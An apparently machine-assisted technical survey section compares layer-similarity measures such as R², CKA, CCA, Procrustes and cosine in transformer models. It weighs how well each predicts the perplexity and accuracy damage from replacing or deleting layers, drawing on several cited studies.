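The update score can rank the layers in a fourth order. It is 1 for the stretching layer and 0.5 for the replacing layer. For the noisy rotation, it depends on the angle, which doesn't affect the other three scores. It is 0.89 at 90 degrees and 0 with no rotation, because the layer then adds only noise. If the angle is below about 29 degrees, the noisy rotation ranks last.

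### Do real representations show the same disagreements?

Ding and colleagues compared BERT models trained from different random starting points. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. According to CKA, the seventh layer was closer to the seventh layer of the other model than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell in between. Two layers of the same model had to be four or five layers apart before they differed more than matching layers of different models.

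In their test of deleting the smallest principal components, PWCCA detected the change first, after 55% of them were gone, followed by Procrustes distance and then CKA. This order is what we would expect if the scores differ because of how they weight components, since CKA gives the small ones less weight than the other two scores do.

Scores that ignore variance can also miss differences between layers. In translation encoders, Kornblith and colleagues found that feature scale differs between attention and feed-forward sublayers. CCA cannot detect this difference, because stretching features by unequal amounts does not change its score.

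*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* tested which combinations of two scores can occur by adjusting artificial data until both scores, measured against the same brain recording, came as close as possible to chosen targets. On one recording, a Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed an even higher R² from ordinary regression, while an R² of 0.9 could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

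The first result follows from ν² ≤ R². The paper uses the angle-based Procrustes score, so a score of 0.9 means an angle of 9 degrees, which gives a ν² of about 0.98. R² must be at least that high.

The paper also found that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA on that recording, but this does not hold for all data. In the earlier example, where a layer adds unrelated content to one of 4,096 equal features, ν² is 0.95 but CKA is 0.30.

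Restricting the maps even further can also make the scores disagree. In a 2025 comparison by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, discussed in *Contravariance Theory*, vision transformers matched well under linear maps and rotations but poorly under maps that only pair individual features. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so the poor match doesn't show that the models compute different things.

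A study of speech models found much more agreement between measures. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 speech representations with the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. They used CKA, Procrustes similarity and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between items in one representation with those in another. The rankings from any two measures correlated at 0.94 to 0.97.

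Much of this agreement came from easy cases. Eleven of the 27 representations came from networks with random weights or from a model trained on images, and on every measure, most of these ranked near the bottom. Among the other sixteen, the correlation between CKA and Procrustes rankings fell to 0.78. Ranking the steps within one trained language model is probably more like ranking these sixteen, because the steps' scores often lie close together. The study also leaves out R², which measures linearity most directly.

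Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of items to compare matters more than the choice of measure. In the English data, pretrained models beat simple acoustic features by 0.055 on average, but this gap differed by 0.146 on average between two random selections of five vowel categories. For a step between layers, the corresponding choice is which tokens to include. However, Whipp's profiles of feed-forward blocks hardly changed from one English text to another, so this choice may matter less for R² on thousands of tokens than for distances among five vowels.

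### Jagged profiles in three small models

Whipp's study shows how much the order of layers within a single model can depend on the score. It uses three models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, each with 12 layers and 768 features. Each score in the table is the held-out R² of the exact best affine map from a feed-forward block's input to its output. The scores exclude the effects of attention. They also exclude the nonlinearity of normalisation, because these models normalise a state before it enters the block.

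| Feed-forward block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

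The scores neither rise nor fall steadily with depth. In llama-160m, a block that scores 0.98 comes directly before one that scores 0.39.

The scores don't support the idea that GELU blocks share a profile. GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU, but the correlation between their twelve scores is about −0.2. Pythia's correlation with llama-160m is about 0.7, even though llama-160m uses SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of the input together. Both correlations are uncertain because they are computed from only twelve blocks per model.

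The comparison doesn't fully support Whipp's conclusion that training causes these differences, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* notes that Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel. Its feed-forward block therefore reads the state before the attention block adds to it, whereas GPT-2's reads it afterwards. Training one architecture several times, on different data or from different starting points, would be a cleaner test.

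The unexplained variance is also a poor guide to what kind of nonlinearity a block contains. Whipp added products of features, and the small gains were unrelated to how much variance the linear map had missed, with a correlation of 0.004 over the 36 blocks. Even with SwiGLU, which multiplies by design, these products explained little of the remaining variance.

### Two ways to score above 0.9

A high R² can mean that a linear map predicts most features well, or that it predicts one dominant direction well. To tell these apart, Whipp compared R² with the median R² over features and with the effective rank, the smallest number of output directions a linear map needs to reach 90% of the full R².

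| Block | R² | Median R² over features | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 3 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia, block 4 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia, block 12 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Pythia, block 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama, block 1 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |

(Whipp counts from zero, so GPT-2's block 3 is block 2 in the paper, and Pythia's block 1 is block 0.)

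GPT-2's third block has the highest R² of the 36 blocks, but the linear map barely predicts its typical feature. R² is high because one direction holds about 90% of the output variance (an effective rank of 1), and the map predicts that direction almost perfectly. The block is a milder version of the replacing layer. Pythia's first block has a lower R², but the map predicts most of its features well and needs 376 directions to do so.

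The median also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of axes. A random rotation of the GPT-2 block's outputs would spread the dominant direction over all 768 features and raise the median to about 0.99, while the overall R² and the effective rank would stay the same. The low median therefore shows that the dominant direction lies close to a few feature axes. Pythia's last block needs only four directions and still has a median of 0.90, probably because those directions are spread over most of the features.

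Whipp also measured R² for two feed-forward blocks of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The values were 0.04 to 0.07, but Whipp treats them as only a rough indication.

### A reversal inside GPT-2

In a second run with about 30,000 tokens per block, Whipp also measured the cosine similarity between each token's predicted and actual output, averaged over tokens. The two scores rank the same two GPT-2 blocks in opposite order:

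| GPT-2 feed-forward block | R² | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | 0.954 | 0.650 |
| Block 11 | 0.736 | 0.845 |

The scores rank layers differently here because they weight tokens differently. R² adds up squared errors, so tokens with long output vectors count for more, while the average cosine counts every token equally. If all output vectors in block 2 had the same length, an R² of 0.954 would mean an average cosine above 0.9. The measured average is 0.650, so most tokens must have much shorter output vectors than a few others, and the map must predict the short ones poorly.

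Suppose 1% of the tokens hold 92% of the total squared length and the map predicts them exactly. If the other 99% have a cosine of 0.65, R² is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.65², or about 0.954, and the average cosine is about 0.65. Both nearly match the measured values.

The first token of each passage may produce these long outputs. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in GPT-2 only on the first token. Whipp used passages of 128 tokens, so first tokens make up only 0.8% of the data, but a linear map could score well just by distinguishing them from the rest. Whipp attributes the effect to outlier features and does not single out particular tokens. Scoring the block again without first tokens would show whether they are responsible.

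llama-160m shows no such reversal. Its second block scores lower than its eleventh on both R² (0.402 against 0.527) and cosine (0.588 against 0.711).

### Another study finds 0.95 in every GPT-2 layer

*Variance Is Not Importance*, by Samuel Salfati of the company fraQtl AI Research, reports an R² of about 0.95 for every layer of GPT-2. Whipp's scores for the same model range from 0.22 to 0.996. The two studies measured different things:

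| | Jagged profile (0.22 to 0.996) | Flat profile (about 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Output of the feed-forward block | Everything the layer adds, including attention |
| Input | Normalised state | State before normalisation |
| Denominator | Variance around the mean | Total squared length, including the mean |
| Map | Least squares with a constant term | Ridge regression onto the leading output directions, with no constant term |
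| Tokens scored | Held out from the fit | The 8,192 tokens used for the fit |

Computing R² on the same tokens used for fitting inflates the score, but by too little to explain the gap. With 8,192 tokens and 768 features, it would raise a true R² of 0.22 only to about 0.29. The ridge penalty and the restriction to leading directions can only lower the score on those tokens.

The uncentered denominator could have a much larger effect. If the mean update made up 94% of the total squared length and the map reproduced it, a centered R² of 0.22 would become an uncentered R² of 0.95. Including attention also changes the target, which could make it harder or easier to predict. The papers alone don't show which difference matters most. Finding out would require changing one choice at a time on the same recorded states.

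The restriction to leading directions may explain why the GPT-2 profile is so flat. Salfati kept just enough directions to hold 95% of the squared length of the updates, so a map that writes only to those directions can hardly score above 0.95, however linear the layer is. Scores of about 0.95 everywhere could mean that every layer reached this limit. The values also seem to be a summary, since the table repeats "≈ 0.95" in rows for blocks 15, 25 and 31, even though GPT-2 has only 12 blocks.

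For Mistral 7B, the same method gives scores that rise with depth:

| Mistral 7B layer | 1 | 6 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the update | 0.168 | 0.452 | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.930 |

Salfati interprets the rise as a sign that early layers construct features nonlinearly and late layers refine them almost linearly. The first layer may also score low because every occurrence of a token enters it as the same vector, since Mistral does not add position information to its token vectors. Attention then adds something different in each context, and no map from the token's own vector can predict that difference.

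The scores of the middle layers are also hard to interpret, because Mistral has 4,096 features and the fit used only 8,192 tokens. Without a penalty, such a fit would reach an R² of about 0.5 even on unrelated data, so the values for layers 6 and 16 depend heavily on the strength of the ridge penalty. If the penalty was the same at every depth, it would also have shrunk the fit most where the hidden states have the smallest norms, usually in the early layers.

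### Higher cosine, lower linearity

Training can also push two scores in opposite directions, as it did when Razzhigaev and colleagues used a cosine penalty to make small models less linear. The models had the Mistral architecture, with 150 million and 650 million parameters, and learned from simple stories and textbooks. The penalty was

penalty = λ × sum over layers of (1 − cosine between adjacent states)

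With the penalty, the larger model also did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, with an average of 46.1 instead of 43.3.

Razzhigaev and colleagues say that their hypothesis, more nonlinear processing to compensate for more similar states, needs further study. The formula linking the state score to the update score shows what evidence it would take. Suppose a layer trained without the penalty has an update score of 0.5 and a q (the variance of the updates relative to that of the new states) of 0.10. The penalty could lower the update score in at least two ways:

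| | q | Update score | State score | Unpredictable share of new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The predictable half of the update disappears | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The unpredictable part grows | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Only the last row fits the hypothesis, and it is the only row where the state score falls. In the experiment, the update scores fell, but they are lower in both cases, so the result doesn't show that nonlinear processing increased. Even if the state score had fallen, the extra content could have come from either nonlinear computation or other tokens.

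The penalty also takes the cosine of the raw states, while the linearity score centers them first. A model could therefore reduce the penalty by adding a large shared vector to all its states. If that vector had nine times the squared length of the variation around it, adjacent states would have a cosine of about 0.9 even if their variation were unrelated. Centering removes the shared vector, so the linearity score could fall at the same time. Measuring q and the length of the mean state in models trained with and without the penalty would help separate these explanations.

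## Which score predicts what happens when a layer is replaced?

A high R² suggests that a linear map could stand in for a layer. To test this directly, researchers put the fitted map into the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. An increase of 5 points is more serious for a model that starts at 10 than for one that starts at 60.

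Researchers also delete layers, which amounts to predicting that the new state equals the old one. Deletion leaves a squared error of q, as a share of the new states' variance, and the best linear map reduces this to q × (1 − update score). R² is therefore the natural score for predicting the effect of replacing a layer, and cosine similarity or Block Influence for predicting the effect of deleting one.

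Both tests measure how well a replacement works in one model on one kind of text, and the result depends on the later layers as well as on the one replaced. Neither test is therefore enough to show whether a step is linear. A map that fails as a replacement might still transfer a probe accurately from one layer to the next.

### Swapping one feed-forward block

Whipp replaced each feed-forward block in turn with its least-squares map and left the rest of the model unchanged.

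| Block | R² | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, block 4 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.96 | 76 |
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, block 11 | 0.86 | 12 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 11 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.66 | 56 |
| llama-160m, block 11 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| llama-160m, block 2 | 0.47 | 19 |
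| Pythia-160m, block 2 | 0.45 | 63 |

Replacing the first block of llama-160m nearly triples its perplexity, from about 41 to 117. The first block of GPT-2 has a much lower R², but replacing it raises perplexity by only 4%. In TinyLlama, two blocks have an R² of 0.04 to 0.07, yet replacing either one raises perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8.

R² still partly predicts the damage. For blocks 2 and 11 of the three small models, ranking by R² gives nearly the same order as ranking by damage, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. The worst mismatches are in early blocks, which Whipp describes as critical almost regardless of how well a linear map fits them. The mismatch also appeared on *Moby-Dick*, where replacing the first block of llama-160m caused 72 points of damage.

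In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Peter Balogh made the same kind of swap in six models and found equally large differences between them. Swapping a block of GPT-2 Large never raised perplexity by more than 3.7%, while in Pythia-2.8B the increase ranged from 1.9% for the eleventh block to 513% for the first. Balogh also measured the change in loss for each token in GPT-2 Medium. The swap made almost no difference for most tokens, and a small minority accounted for the increase in loss. Membership in this minority could not be predicted from a token's identity. The average change in loss per token type in one set of Wikipedia articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with the average in another set.

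### Why a small error can do large damage

Suppose a replacement adds a small error eᵢ to the state along each direction i. If the errors are unrelated to the slope of the loss, and the directions are chosen so that they don't interact, the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by approximately

½ × (h₁e₁² + h₂e₂² + …)

where each e² is averaged over tokens and hᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves along direction i. R² adds up the same squared errors but gives them all equal weight. A map can therefore have a high R² and do great damage if its errors fall on a low-variance direction to which later layers are sensitive. Errors in an early block also pass through more layers, which can amplify them.

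Adding Whipp's products of features to the linear map for the first block of llama-160m cut the increase in perplexity from 76 to 43, although R² rose by only 0.002. The products accounted for about 5% of the variance that the linear map had left unexplained, but eliminated more than 40% of the perplexity increase.

An experiment in *Variance Is Not Importance* shows that reducing the squared error can even make the model worse. When Salfati skipped the last feed-forward block of Mistral 7B, which amounts to predicting zero for its output, perplexity rose by 3.05 points. When he instead replaced the output with its average, perplexity rose by 4.51 points, although the average is the best constant prediction and so has a smaller squared error than zero.

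Salfati also projected the states at blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto their highest-variance directions:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Perplexity tripled even when the projected states kept 99.9% of the variance, although part of the increase may have built up over the six blocks. Because a projection is a linear map, this suggests that a high state score does not guarantee a small rise in perplexity when a layer is replaced.

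Salfati explains the result by defining importance as variance times sensitivity. But the same study found sensitivity was roughly equal in all 768 directions, which would make importance about as concentrated as variance. Outlier tokens may explain the result better. GPT-2 has massive activations on the first token, and if that token accounts for most of the variance, the top eight directions could capture that token well but miss most of the content of every other token.

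### Replacing several layers at once

In 2024, Razzhigaev and colleagues used their linearity score to shrink models. They removed the most linear layers one after another, and in some versions replaced them with linear maps trained to imitate the original layers. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose less with the trained maps than with deletion alone. This result favours replacing layers over deleting them, but it doesn't separate the effect of the maps from that of the training, or show that the linearity score picks better layers than another rule would.

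Salfati replaced layers in Mistral 7B with linear maps, without any training. Replacing the last layer raised perplexity by 1.71, from a baseline of about 11.3, and cut that layer's parameters from 218 million to 6.3 million. Replacing five layers in sequence raised perplexity by 151, and the R² of successive fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Salfati's explanation is that the residual connection carries each map's errors forward, and that each replacement shifts the inputs of later layers, which makes the next fit worse.

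R² may have fallen because of the order in which the layers were replaced. The first value, 0.94, is close to the last layer's score in the intact model (0.93), and layer 26 scores only 0.64 in that model. If Salfati worked backwards from the last layer, each replacement left the inputs of the remaining layers unchanged, and R² would still have fallen about as far. Comparing each fit with one on the intact model's states would show how much a shift in the inputs contributes.

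Retraining can hide the damage from replacing several blocks. Balogh replaced five of the 24 feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Medium, and after light fine-tuning, perplexity was no higher than the original model's. With longer training, a version with four replaced blocks had a perplexity 10.2% lower than the original model's. But fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, which weakens Balogh's claim that the original blocks were harmful. Whipp found a similar pattern when replacing GPT-2's second block. After brief training, the linear replacement scored 6.9 points better than the original block without that training, but the original block scored 20.7 points better after the same training.

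### When deletion beats a fitted map

In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced attention blocks with least-squares maps from each token's own state. They kept the residual connection and did not retrain the model. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.2% on eight tests. It averaged 69.8% whether eight of its 32 attention blocks were replaced or deleted. Replacement did better than deletion for sixteen blocks (62.5% against 55.2%), and by a wider margin for eight whole layers (59.3% against 40.2%).

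The maps did worse when the text changed. The next table gives perplexities after deleting or replacing eight attention blocks. C4 is a collection of web pages.

| Text for fitting | Text for testing | Llama-3.1-8B, deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, replaced | Mistral-7B, deleted | Mistral-7B, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | WikiText | 7.39 | 7.18 | 6.81 | 5.59 |
| C4 | C4 | 11.35 | 11.37 | 9.20 | 9.08 |
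| C4 | WikiText | 7.48 | 9.57 | 6.81 | 7.33 |
| WikiText | C4 | 11.40 | 12.22 | 9.20 | 9.85 |

On the text used for fitting, the maps did better than deletion in three of four cases and were almost equal to it in the fourth. On the other text, they did worse in all four. This doesn't contradict Whipp's finding that R² profiles are stable across texts, because Whipp fitted new maps for each text. A block can be equally linear on two texts and still need a different map for each, especially if the map has to predict the information that attention brings in from other tokens.

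### Fitting the map: squared error or cosine

In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues removed eight consecutive layers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared ways of filling the gap. They inserted a matrix T after the last feed-forward block before the gap, chosen so that

state after attention + feed-forward output × T ≈ state after the removed layers

They measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, and average accuracy on six other tests.

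| Replacement | Perplexity | Accuracy, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.11 | 100% |
| Deletion only | 2,217 | 82.5% |
| Orthogonal T | 701 | 85.7% |
| Diagonal T | 89 | 88.4% |
| Any T, least squares | 21.2 | 89.6% |
| Any T, cosine | 15.9 | 90.7% |

The cosine fit maximises the average cosine similarity between each token's predicted and actual update. It cannot beat least squares on squared error over the fitting data, but it gave a lower perplexity. Minimising squared error with the same optimiser gave a perplexity of 20.6, so the training method doesn't explain the difference. Least squares probably does worse because it gives more weight to tokens with long vectors. The cosine objective ignores the overall scale of T, so the scale depends on the matrix training started from, which was the identity.

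The text used to fit the maps mattered more than the objective. The table shows maps fitted on SlimOrca, a set of instructions and answers. Fitting on answers generated by the model itself gave a perplexity of 13.6 with least squares and 13.2 with cosine, while fitting on ordinary web text gave 26.7 and 25.1.

Because the orthogonal T did poorly, Shopkhoev and colleagues conclude that scaling matters much more than rotation. But their fit didn't allow T to apply an overall rescaling to the feed-forward output to match the combined update of eight layers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether ν², which allows one rescaling, would predict damage.

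A replacement can also look much worse by perplexity than by accuracy. Deletion multiplied perplexity by about 700, yet the model kept 82.5% of its original accuracy, partly because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right.

### Choosing the layers: cosine, CCA or CKA

Cosine similarity is the most common score for choosing which layers to delete. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza and colleagues compared it with the loss of accuracy from deleting each of 28 middle layers in three models, on ten datasets. The correlation between how much a layer changed the direction of the hidden states and the change in accuracy when it was deleted was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would be perfect prediction.

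Their figure of 93.8% wrong estimates counts every layer whose rank was not exactly right, even if it was close. By that standard, a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Still, 53.6% of the ranks were substantially wrong. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of the states, but deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66%. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this drop to later layers amplifying the layer's small change.

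*ReplaceMe* gives more support to cosine similarity. When Shopkhoev and colleagues tried removing each run of eight consecutive layers from Llama 3 8B, accuracy was highest where the cosine distance across the run was lowest. Euclidean distance was misleading, since shorter distances went with lower accuracy. This is probably because early hidden states have small norms, so even a large relative change covers a small distance.

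Erdogan and colleagues instead choose attention blocks by their canonical correlations ρᵢ. They prove that, for input and output of equal width,

1 − R² ≤ (1 − ρ₁²) + (1 − ρ₂²) + … + (1 − ρ_d²)

This bound is almost always too loose to usefully limit the error. The left side never exceeds 1, but with 4,096 features the right side is below 1 only if the average squared correlation is above 0.9997. Ranking layers by the bound gives the same order as ranking them by the CCA score. R² would give the exact error from the same covariance matrices.

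They report that this rule beats cosine distance, but their comparison doesn't establish it:

| Attention blocks replaced | Mistral-7B, CCA rule | Mistral-7B, cosine rule | Llama-3.1-8B, CCA rule | Llama-3.1-8B, cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 68.3 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 58.0 |

The paper's appendix lists the same selected blocks of Mistral-7B for both rules at all four sizes, so the choice of rule cannot explain the gap of 0.6 points at twelve blocks. The only large gap is for sixteen blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, but the individual test scores printed for the cosine rule average 62.5, not 58.0. These scores are identical to those for the CCA rule, which suggests a copying error, so the true size of the gap is unknown.

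Two recent studies tested CKA. One of them, *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), merges groups of similar layers to halve the size of thirteen language models. Grouping layers by CKA gave lower perplexity than grouping them by cosine similarity in four models, by 25.3 points on average. Cosine similarity gave lower perplexity in the other nine, by 9.3 points on average. In the four models where it did worse, grouping by cosine similarity had put 46–58% of all layers into a single group.

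*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) compares several scores with the measured damage from removing runs of layers in transformers that reconstruct 3D scenes from images. The correlation with damage was above 0.90 for cosine similarity and CCA, and about 0.9 for CKA. CKA came closest to the amount of damage, with an average error of 0.12 compared with about 0.25 for the other two. These correlations are much higher than those for single layers in language models, perhaps because the runs differ in length. Longer runs change the states more, and removing them does more damage, so almost any measure of change would correlate with damage.

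None of these comparisons includes least-squares R² as a rule for choosing layers. Whipp's swaps are the most direct evidence of how well R² predicts the damage from a replacement, but they cover only feed-forward blocks, mostly in small models.

### In defence of activation scores

Scoring layers from their hidden states takes much less compute than removing layers and testing the model each time. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* estimates that using CKA reduces the work from about 33 GPU hours to less than one for a 48-layer vision model and 100 scenes. Hinostroza and colleagues recommend measuring the loss of accuracy directly, but acknowledge that this requires a lot of compute.

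Activation scores also don't require choosing a task, but the effect of deleting a layer can vary greatly between tasks, so there is no single amount of damage per layer for a score to predict. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of programming problems. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 25%.

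A score can correctly describe the geometry of a step without predicting damage to the model. A layer that rotates every state by 90 degrees is exactly linear, but deleting it could ruin the model because later layers were trained on the rotated states. Deleting eight attention blocks from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but this small drop doesn't show whether those blocks were linear.
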